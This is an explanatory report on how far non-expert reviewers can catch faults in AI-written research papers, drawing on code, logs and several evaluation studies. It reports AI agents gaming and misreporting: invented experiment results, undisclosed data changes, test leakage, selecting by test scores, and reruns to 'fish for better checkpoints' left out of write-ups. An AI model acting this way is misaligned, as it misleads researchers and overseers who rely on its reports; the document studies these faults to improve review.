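| A lower penalty shows that the network has become more compositional | No experiment tested this | Missed for want of expertise |
| Nothing about the shaded bands around the curves | They show the spread over three or four runs | Missed because no claim covers it |

The textbook does describe LSTMs, so a checker who looked it up would have no reason to object. Another reference lists "Mentor" as a coauthor, apparently because a program mistook a job title for a name. This fault is more visible, but the developers did not mention it.

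A review of the paper alone would therefore have flagged several mistakes, but they take only minutes to correct. Noticing the 100% score would have changed one side conclusion. With the captions and text corrected, the paper would still have tested the wrong penalty on sums the network had already seen.

### The two rejected papers

Of the other two manuscripts, one scored 3, 3 and 3 and the other scored 3, 7 and 4, according to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*. The lower-scoring one tested whether wrong labels in the training data make a model overconfident. Its text gives the accuracy without wrong labels as 85%, but the figure shows 75%. The text also gives the highest calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy) as 0.35, but the figure shows about 0.24. Non-experts would catch both errors by comparing the paper's text with its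 figures.

The same paper reports that temperature scaling, a method for correcting overconfidence, brought a small improvement. Yamada and colleagues found code for the method but no sign that the system had used it. They think the program that wrote the paper was given the plan and the code, and treated the experiment as done. One workshop reviewer noticed only that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear.

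A non-expert could catch this invented result by reading the paper, because the figure cited for it shows nothing about temperature scaling. Extra evidence might make the check less reliable if it were the code instead of a result file, because the checker would find a component named "TemperatureScaling" and might approve the claim. A claim that an experiment took place needs a run log as evidence.

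The third paper was about recognizing crop pests in photographs. It gives the dataset size as 25,126 images, but the developers had cut the dataset to a tenth of that before the system used it. A checker could catch this from the record by counting the files. The paper also describes training on several datasets together. The system had tried to write a program to do this but failed, so it trained a separate model on each dataset instead and kept the original description. A workshop reviewer became suspicious from the text alone, because the datasets had different numbers of categories. Non-experts would be unlikely to see why that mattered, but they could catch the fault from the record if the logs showed one training run per dataset.

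### A system that starts from a published paper

A later system from the University of Tokyo avoids some of these problems by starting from research that already works. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their system each of three published papers, along with its code, and asked it to improve on the method. Two of the papers were Miyai's own work, so the team was well placed to judge the results. They checked the new manuscripts for invented content and submitted them to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research.

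They report problems similar to Sakana's: unsuitable citations, misread results and descriptions of things that did not happen. They list the difficulty of detecting such descriptions as a separate risk. Non-experts with access to the record could find some of them, since a description of an experiment without a matching run is the same kind of fault as the temperature scaling result. The baseline comes from its original authors' code, so this system is less likely to omit or misbuild it, as Sakana's first system did with k-fold cross-validation.

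However, the design makes post-hoc selection more likely, because the system keeps modifying its method until a version beats the baseline, for up to 50 rounds. If no version were really better but each had an independent 5% chance of scoring higher by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 beat the baseline. As with the bird program, checking the claims one by one would not lead a non-expert to the versions that lost.

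An automated reviewer gave the Tokyo papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 for papers by AI Scientist-v2. Miyai and colleagues themselves warn that a system can learn to raise review scores without doing better research.

### What the *Nature* paper concedes

Yamada and colleagues still advised readers in 2026 not to take the scientific content of the papers at face value. They list incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in the experiments, duplicate figures and inaccurate citations. The system also invents details such as the hardware it ran on. One paper by the earlier version reported V100 processors when the system had used H100s. A checker could catch that error if the log records the hardware.

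Two other admitted weaknesses would be much harder for non-experts to find. The system has trouble making comparisons fair by giving the new method and the baseline networks of similar size and similar computing time. If the new method wins because its network is larger, the paper's scores can still all be correct. Reviewers checking each claim would then find none that covers the fault, unless the paper says the comparison was fair.

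The other weakness appears in experiments on language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The system sometimes writes code that gives the model the text it is supposed to predict, which produces an impressive score. The developers call this "cheating". A checker would find the same score in the log and approve it, but a specialist would suspect a leak because the score was too good.

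## Faults that show only in the code and logs

Beel and colleagues started from finished papers and worked out what had gone wrong. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) instead designed tests that gave two AI scientist systems four opportunities to take a methodological shortcut, each arranged so that taking it would leave a recognizable trace. The systems were Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, which is meant to assist human researchers but can also run a whole project alone.

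### An invented task

Language models learn from much of the public internet, so a system might do well on a familiar dataset by recalling published solutions. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule determines whether a row's correct label is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as that the row has exactly three triangles, that its fourth symbol is red, and that the first triangle comes before the first diamond.

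The system receives labeled rows and must develop a program that learns to label new ones. Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, they knew how hard each dataset was and the best possible score.

### Easy datasets and the top of the list

A benchmark is a dataset on which researchers compare methods. Someone with many benchmarks to choose from can pick those that make a new method look good. Luo and colleagues made twenty versions of the symbol task, each harder than the last, with more complex rules, longer rows or more kinds of symbols. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the system to pick four. It saw only the names and an earlier best score for each dataset, which they had set by hand, higher for easier datasets.

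Agent Laboratory picked datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. There are 4,845 ways to choose four datasets out of twenty, so chance does not explain this. The datasets' difficulty does not explain it either, because the order of the list changed every time. When Luo and colleagues removed the earlier scores from the instructions, the share was still 79.6%.

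AI Scientist-v2 did respond to the earlier scores. Only about a third of its 1,000 research ideas named any datasets. Among the datasets it chose, the easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47.1% when it had the scores and 18.0% when it did not, close to the 20% expected from random picking. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward easy data, but choosing easy datasets would not clearly make the system look good. Their earlier scores are high and so harder to beat, and the instructions asked for improvements on those scores. Luo and colleagues also report that neither system favored datasets on which its own method did well.

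A paper from either system would correctly name the four datasets it used, and usually no claim would lead a checker to the other sixteen. In most cases, therefore, this fault counts as missed. The instructions asked for a justification of the choice, however, so a paper might claim that "these four datasets cover a range of difficulty". A checker with the original list could see that they were the first four on it. The preference for easy datasets would be harder to notice, because it shows only across hundreds of runs.

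### Perfect scores on noisy data

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches a program during training, as happened with the repeated sums in Sakana's workshop paper. To check whether the systems leaked test data in this way, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it would score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest leakage.

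Luo and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the validation and test data but left the training data clean, so a program that predicted every original label correctly would score about 80% on the test data. In one of Agent Laboratory's runs, the program scored 99.64% on the training data and 79.79% on the test data.

Luo and colleagues found no peeking in 20 runs of each system, but they found that AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset in five of its runs. Test accuracy was far above the ceiling in four of those runs (100% in three and 97.48% in the other) and barely above it in the fifth, at 80.30%. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the change of data.

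Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. One run used a subset of the data and scored 71%, where the ceiling was 70%. A random subset of 1,000 rows would often be off by a point, so the excess means little. In the other run, the system made its own dataset and scored 66%. The reason given in the log was faster training or prototyping. This score was below the ceiling, so it would not have aroused suspicion on its own.

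A non-expert could use the record to catch an undisclosed change of data. The instructions contained a script for loading the right dataset, so a checker would mainly have to see whether the final program used it. This works if the claim is "we tested the method on the full benchmark" and the evidence includes the code that loads the data. But the checker will approve the claim "the method reached 100% accuracy" if the evidence is a result file containing that number.

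A reader could not establish this fault from the paper alone. A perfect score looks like a breakthrough when the earlier best was 80%. A specialist might distrust it but would not know it was impossible, because Luo and colleagues had kept the flipped labels secret.

### Two equally good metrics

A researcher can also mislead by calculating several metrics and reporting only the most favorable one. In real tasks, there is often a good reason to prefer one metric, which makes cherry-picking hard to prove. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing two metrics with equal merit. Both are forms of accuracy in which some rows count more than others:

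weighted accuracy = (sum of the weights of the correctly labeled rows) / (sum of the weights of all rows)

Shape-weighted accuracy weights each row by the number of different shapes in it, from one to four, and color-weighted accuracy weights each row by the number of different colors.

Luo and colleagues then flipped labels in the test data so that the metrics would disagree. In one version, they flipped 30% of the labels on rows with all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. A simple program scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the color-weighted one. In the other version, they did the same to rows with all four colors, and the program scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by color. A system that cherry-picked would report the color metric in the first case and the shape metric in the second.

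Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed the metrics. With the shape metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favorable one. With the color metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three. The shape metric was the favorable one in those three runs, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

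AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used different measures, such as training loss or a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues criticize this as a departure from the assignment. The instructions were somewhat loose, since they referred to "metrics like" the two named ones, but they also required final results on "the provided metrics".

Claim-by-claim review would miss an omitted metric because the reported score is correct. A non-expert could easily notice the omission by comparing the paper with the assignment. But the assignment is not evidence for any particular claim, so someone would have to add this comparison as a separate check.

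### Swapped test scores

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to pick the most promising one. If that choice depends on the test scores, it is the worst form of post-hoc selection. In the bird example, fresh test data corrected the winner's inflated score, but a system that selects by test score has none left.

To test this, Luo and colleagues collected 20 complete projects from each system, all run on clean data. From each project's logs, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, from candidate 1 (best) to candidate 5 (worst).

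Next, they copied each set of five and reversed only the test scores in the copy. Candidate 1 then had the best training and validation scores but the worst test score, and candidate 5 had the opposite. They ran the system's own selection step on the original and altered sets ten times per project, which gave 200 choices for each version. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both.

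With the original scores, AI Scientist-v2 chose candidate 1 in 82.0% of trials and never chose candidate 5. After the swap, it chose candidate 1 in 31.5% and candidate 5 in 49.0%. The swap affected Agent Laboratory less. It chose candidate 1 in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% after, and candidate 5 in 1.0% before and 10.0% after.

The test scores therefore influenced both systems, but the experiment does not measure how much this inflates the results in their papers. In real projects, the candidate with the best validation score usually also does well on the test data, so selecting by either score would often pick the same candidate. The inflation also depends on the size of the test set. If five candidates all had a true accuracy of 80% and chance shifted each score independently, picking the best test score would add about half a percentage point to the reported accuracy with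 the 10,000 test rows that Luo and colleagues provided, and more than three points with 200 test examples, as in Sakana's workshop paper.

As with the bird program, this fault counts as missed because no claim covers it. A non-expert could catch it only if the paper claimed something like "we used the test data only once, at the end". The evidence for that claim would have to include every run, so a checker could see several test scores instead of one.

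### What an auditor found with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the extra files help detect these faults. For each of the four, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half of which had the fault. Because data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, they added some cases by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data and editing the logs to match.

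The auditor was a language model, a May 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one condition, it received the task description, the paper and a few rules for spotting the fault in question. In the other, it also received the logs and code. It answered yes or no to whether each project had the fault, and the table shows how often it reported one.

| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects flagged | Paper alone: sound projects flagged | With logs and code: faulty projects flagged | With logs and code: sound projects flagged |
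|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Half of the projects had the fault, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the paper alone, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones.

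This result counts against paper-only review, because the auditor did little better than guessing even with two advantages that a non-expert reviewer would lack. It saw the whole paper and knew which fault to look for. A stronger model or a human specialist might do better with the same papers, but only if the papers contained some trace of the fault. The leakage cases that Luo and colleagues added by hand may have left no trace, because the researchers describe changing the code and logs but not the paper.

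The logs and code helped the auditor a great deal, but it still made many mistakes. If one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag about eight of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. The score for post-hoc selection may be too low, since the prompt printed for that fault ends with a question about data leakage, apparently because of a copying mistake. But edited logs may have made some faults easier to find than they would be in practice.

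The improvement also doesn't carry over directly to full-record review by non-experts. For post-hoc selection, the auditor received the logs of all attempted experiments and was told to check whether the system had reported only the best one. A non-expert checking one claim would receive only the files linked to that claim. The 74% therefore shows that the complete record contains useful evidence, but a checker still needs a question that directs them to it.

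Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-written paper. Outsiders often have only the code. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), found that 83% of the systems it covered release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and records of the runs. Code alone does not prove that an experiment took place. The code behind one of Sakana's papers, for example, includes temperature scaling that was never used. Without logs, a checker could still notice a wrong dataset in the code but could not count the discarded experiments.

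### Lucky reruns

Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 ran on models that are now old, and their developers built in the selection steps. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that much stronger models in its InnovationEval study had chosen to use post-hoc selection themselves. Owen and Bye (2026) summarize the study in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and the full report by Owen (2026) has the same title.

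Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of post-training, the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

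Neither agent came close. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. In the transcripts, both agents recognized that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score instead of the intended goal, but they don't rule out confusion.

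On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, 15% remained. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which makes the omission hard to catch through claim-by-claim review. A checker who compared the reported score with the result file would approve it, and one who compared the described method with the code would probably approve that too.

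Non-experts have a better chance of catching faults in the transcripts, because these contain plain English. A reviewer doesn't need to understand post-training to see what is wrong with making repeated attempts until one scores well. The fault would count as caught from the record if the reviewer had the claim "the new method caused the improvement" and the relevant page of the transcript. But someone would first have to find that page in the records of a very long project.

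A later model, GPT-6 Astra, left a similar clue in its logs. It scored highest, with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO, which was probably in its training data. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, but the agent had searched the starting code for that name while it worked. A checker who asked whether the method was new could look up the name and find the human paper without already knowing the literature.

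InnovationEval covers one research task and only a few agents, so it can't show how common such reruns are.

### Reading a study and running its code

A preprint from November 2026 compares reading code with running it on a larger scale, although its reviewers were also AI agents. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Samuel Schmidgall, first author of the Agent Laboratory paper, led the project with Rehaan Ahmad. Maier (2026) describes the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

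One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Like Luo and colleagues' auditor when it had only the paper, the referees objected to sound work nearly as often as to faulty work.

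To find out which objections mattered, a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 objections that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' labels were therefore only a rough guide to which objections were fatal. The test covered only faults that a referee had already suspected, so it provides no evidence about faults that nobody thought of.

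Reading the code without running it can be enough for some faults. When the referees were unavailable, the agent editor looked at the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

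After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A non-expert could probably use the record to catch the three problems in the list. The prompt is ordinary text, and catching the other two takes only simple code and a clear claim, such as "the program solved these problems itself". But turning a vague objection into a program that tests it takes research skill, which non-expert reviewers lack by definition. They could read the output of a script that someone else had prepared, but that person would have chosen what to test.

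The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and audits reproduced every headline finding they tested. Such links would save non-experts much of the work in a full-record review. They would not show whether the paper describes each number correctly, because a ledger could link a misattributed number to a real file. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines such misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents.

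The agents were worst at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. That conclusion does not follow, because an experiment may be too small to detect a real effect. A non-expert without training in statistics would probably accept it, since "no significant effect" sounds like "no effect" and the number in the result file would match. This fault counts as missed for lack of expertise, although a one-line explanation might teach a checker to spot it.

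Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That finding deserves some caution because, according to Maier, it comes from two language models that compared the text of 202 agent studies with human preprints, and the advantage was due entirely to the first of the 35 laboratories. The preprint itself reports that all 21 text-only AI judges it tested failed a simple check using text with scrambled words.

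Human papers can also have faults that appear only when someone runs the code. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system whose agents test research claims by running the original authors' programs. One paper, on a statistical method called MMD-FUSE, gives a value for a setting called temperature, but its released code does not use that value. A fresh run revealed the mismatch, which could not be detected from the reported results.

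## Research plans that copied earlier work

Code and logs show what a system did, but rarely whether somebody else had done it before.

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested whether language models can come up with original research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, they collected 49 ideas by human researchers on seven topics in language processing and had a language model generate ideas on the same topics. Experts rated the AI ideas as more novel without knowing which ideas were the model's. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the comparison favored the model somewhat, because it produced a large number of candidates to choose from.

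Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 AI-written research documents, mostly plans for experiments, to 13 experts and told them to look for earlier work with the same content. By contrast, a reviewer who rates novelty can give a high score just because nothing seems familiar.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the whole method matched one or two earlier papers, step for step. A 4 meant a large part of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. A 3 meant some similarity but no exact match, and a 1 meant the document was completely new.

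Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) received a 4 or 5, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed the overlap. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work, and only a few were completely original. The copied documents did not acknowledge their sources.

The true share could be lower than 24%, because people who are told to look for overlap will probably find more of it, and authors may be quick to recognize their own ideas in someone else's plan. It could also be higher, because the experts may have missed sources they did not know.

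The copied documents had passed the novelty checks of the systems that wrote them. Automated plagiarism detectors also did poorly when Gupta and Pruthi tested them in controlled experiments. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) distinguishes copying text from copying ideas and notes that AI tools can easily rephrase text. A detector that looks for matching words will miss a copied idea once the text has been rephrased. For example, *AgentRxiv* (2025) reports that three plagiarism detectors found no plagiarism in the abstracts of its AI agents' best papers. When the researchers read the papers, they found mostly variations on existing algorithms.

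### One plan beside its source

*Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, one of the plans from the study by Si and colleagues, copied *Generating with Confidence* (2023) by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun. The plan proposes a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer.

Lin and colleagues ask a model the same question m times and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. Let w_jk be the similarity of answers j and k, from 0 to 1. The answers form a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which w_jk is the strength of the link between two answers. One of their measures of confidence in answer j is its average similarity to all the answers, including itself:

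confidence_j = (1/m) × Σ w_jk

The sum runs over k from 1 to m. If four of five answers agree completely and the fifth has nothing in common with them, each of the four scores 0.8 and the fifth scores 0.2.

The AI-written plan has the same four steps:

| Step | AI-written plan | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The model produces several lines of reasoning about one problem | The model answers one question several times |
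| Compare | The model judges each line of reasoning in light of the others | A program measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning |
| Connect | A graph links lines of reasoning that support each other | A graph links answers that resemble each other |
| Score | The graph's connections give the uncertainty | The graph's connections give the uncertainty |

The two documents use different vocabulary, and "resonance" is the plan's own term. One of the experts who rated the plan for Si and colleagues wrote that they hadn't seen, and couldn't find, any earlier work with exactly the same idea. Lin and colleagues' paper had been public for about a year.

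### Finding the earlier paper

A non-expert would not know that Lin and colleagues' paper exists, so the copying in the resonance plan counts as missed for lack of expertise, like the false claim of novelty in the e-fold manuscript. An expert can miss the copying too, as this example shows.

A search tool would help with some cases. For the e-fold manuscript, searching for the method's name was enough. For the resonance plan, the checker would have to leave out the invented term and search for something like "estimating uncertainty from the similarity of several answers". AI search can do much of this rephrasing, but the checker still has to recognize the right paper among the results.

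Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much search helps language models judge originality in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They took ideas from papers submitted to ICLR whose reviewers had agreed about the ideas' originality, added AI-generated ideas, and asked six models which ideas were new. Giving the models five abstracts of related work usually made little difference. A newer model with unlimited web search scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the best model given only five abstracts scored 0.11 higher at a tenth of the cost.

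Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which search had turned the model's correct verdict on an idea's novelty into a wrong one. In one, the idea combined two concepts in a way that human reviewers considered new. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, the model dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts. In another, the model correctly recognized an idea as a mixture of known parts, then decided it was new after comparing it with the papers the search returned.

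Non-experts could easily mistake an empty search for evidence that an idea is new. A checker who finds the earlier paper can answer "contradicted", but one who finds nothing should answer "cannot tell", because they may have searched for the wrong words. Sakana's original novelty check did not make this distinction.

Experts are still better than AI judges at recognizing unoriginal ideas, but they are slow. For Sternlicht and colleagues, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas, each with one AI-generated idea and one from a highly rated human paper. Without knowing which ideas came from AI, the professor preferred the human idea in every pair and considered none of the AI ideas novel. The strongest AI judge had gotten 25 of the same pairs wrong. The professor took about ten minutes per pair.

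### Comparing two given papers

Once somebody has found the earlier paper, the rest of the check is much easier to divide. A checker could take one row of the table above and judge whether the two descriptions amount to the same step. Three of the four rows need little more than careful reading. The "compare" row is harder because the plan has the model evaluate its own reasoning, whereas Lin and colleagues calculate similarity with a separate program. Only someone who knows the field could say whether this difference is a real improvement or a minor change.

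Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, automated this kind of comparison. They rewrote each of 95 recent papers as four proposals that looked new. The most heavily disguised version started from a different theory and replaced specific numbers with general statements. Their program received a proposal and up to 20 papers, including the one it was rewritten from. It extracted two or three claims from the proposal, compared each with similar claims in the papers, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully the earlier claim covered the new one. A stronger language model read all the comparisons and decided whether the proposal was new.

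The program rejected 367 of 380 disguised proposals and named the right source for 366 of those. When Liu and colleagues removed the original paper from the list, the program rejected only 18, so it was responding mainly to the copied source.

The program did not have to search the whole literature, the same language model disguised the papers and gave the verdicts, and no non-experts took part. Still, the result suggests that most copying is recognizable from a few small comparisons, even when the wording is very different. If someone attached the earlier paper to the record, a plan with a score of 5 would probably count as caught from the record. A plan with a score of 4 would be harder to catch, because the checkers would need two or three earlier papers and someone would have to judge how much of the method was left.

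The results also show a problem with the weakest-link rule, under which one "contradicted" flags a paper. Liu and colleagues tried a similar rule, rejecting a proposal if any central claim matched earlier work. This caught all 380 disguised proposals but also rejected 56.8% of a set of ideas that the program should have kept, while the normal procedure rejected 1.5%. Comparing individual claims is useful, but most good papers combine something new with something old, so somebody has to look at the comparisons together before concluding that a paper contains nothing new.

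Splitting a proposal into claims can also hide the copied part. In another test, Liu and colleagues inserted a contribution from a known paper into each of 100 new ideas. The program ranked the right paper first in only 25 cases, partly because it had overlooked the inserted claim or merged it with another when listing the claims. A simple word search using the whole proposal ranked the right paper first in 74. A non-expert review would have the same weakness if the person listing the claims left out the borrowed one.

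### Human papers reuse ideas too

Reviews of human papers support the Sakana team's argument that human authors often miss related work too. Liu and colleagues collected 160 ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023 in which a reviewer said an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of these. Partial overlap is evidently common and often forgivable, so placement in Gupta and Pruthi's middle category, which held 32% of documents, is weak evidence of a fault.

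The argument is less convincing for documents with a score of 5. If every step of a method has already appeared elsewhere, the method contributes nothing new, even if the system arrived at it independently and the missing citation may be an honest mistake. Partial overlap is harder to judge. Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher, told *Nature* in 2025 that the method in one AI-written manuscript closely resembled his own, but not closely enough for him to call it plagiarism.

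AI systems also produce ideas that people later pursue. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the abstracts of 30 influential papers and had it generate 3,000 research ideas. For 407 of them, or about 14%, at least one of the proposed contributions appeared in later papers by researchers and none appeared in the earlier papers checked. The program should have kept these ideas in the test of the strict rule. The figure is rough because another language model did the matching and compared each idea with only a few papers. Some of the ideas may also have been obvious next steps.

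In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that automated research could reuse other people's ideas without proper credit, and say it is unclear whether AI could produce ideas that resemble great conceptual leaps. By October 2026, Liu and colleagues had cited several AI results that looked like real discoveries. These results show what AI can do at its best, but a checker still has to judge each paper separately.

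### What thousands of scientists thought of AI ideas

If non-experts can't judge novelty, a review could leave that question to a program. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) compared such programs with experts. The researchers invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the problems in their own papers, and 6,749 took part. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true, and willingness to pursue the idea.

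Three language models rated the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any question. A correlation of 0.35 means that one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly helped.

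The models also rated the AI ideas as more novel. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36. The survey did not establish how experts would compare the two groups. But Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* that models consistently rate AI-written research questions as highly novel and that human experts disagree.

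Stricter instructions do not solve the problem, at least when models judge methods. In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve models approved an average of 74% of research plans that human reviewers had considered unsound. When told to reject any plan that was not clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound plans but only 36% of the sound ones.

Low agreement with experts partly reflects the limits of the experts' own judgments. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) examined 98 ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, each rated by two to four experts. It repeatedly split each idea's ratings into two groups and correlated the group averages. For novelty, the correlation was only 0.26. Bao and colleagues also found that scientists rated an idea as less novel the more it resembled their own, which suggests that a rating depends heavily on what the reader already knows. The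 scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may also have affected their ratings.

This is a reason to ask non-experts whether a particular earlier paper describes the same step, rather than how novel a paper is. Two people can then look at the same passages and explain why they disagree.

### The same ideas after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang later tested whether AI ideas still seemed better than human ones once people had carried them out. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

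Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas, including on novelty. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. Novelty scores may have fallen because disappointing results made an idea seem less original, or because the finished paper made it clearer how little was new, so the drop does not prove that the reviewers had found earlier work. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites this and other expert studies as evidence that more novel ideas may be less feasible in practice.

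## 135 follow-up papers written by the agents of 2026

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that built on their own papers. Nine AI agents then tried to carry out the ideas. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading their output. None of the 135 papers the agents produced met all the conditions the scientists had set.

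The study resembles a claim-by-claim review in which experts chose the questions and an AI judge answered them. It therefore helps to separate knowing which questions to ask about a paper from being able to answer them, two skills that non-experts might lack.

### From a scientist's conditions to a list of questions

The 15 original papers come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science, and all their experiments ran on computers. For each paper, one of its authors described a follow-up in two or three sentences and stated what it would have to achieve. Some follow-ups called for a better method. About half asked exploratory questions, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

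Claude Opus 5 turned these replies into instructions for the agents and two lists of questions. One list covers integrity, for instance whether the numbers in the paper come from the logs. The other covers the required files and the scientific goals. Most questions have a yes-or-no answer. A few use grades such as "sound", "minor issues" and "unsound", and only the top grade passes. The instructions contained every condition, so no agent failed because of a hidden requirement.

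The scientists then went through the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. One draft required a new measuring strategy to do better on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version replaced this with a criterion that a checker can apply using a table of results. On at least four of the five functions, the strategy had to match the final accuracy of two older methods with at most half as many measurements.

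Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds so that it could review and improve its work.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine agents, was also the judge. It read each paper with its code and logs and answered all the questions four times. A paper passed a question if at least three of the four answers were favorable. There were on average about 18 integrity questions per paper, and nearly 80 questions in all. A paper passed the integrity check only if it passed every integrity question, which is the same as Ought's weakest-link rule.

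### What the judge found

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The results differed greatly between agents:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
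| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

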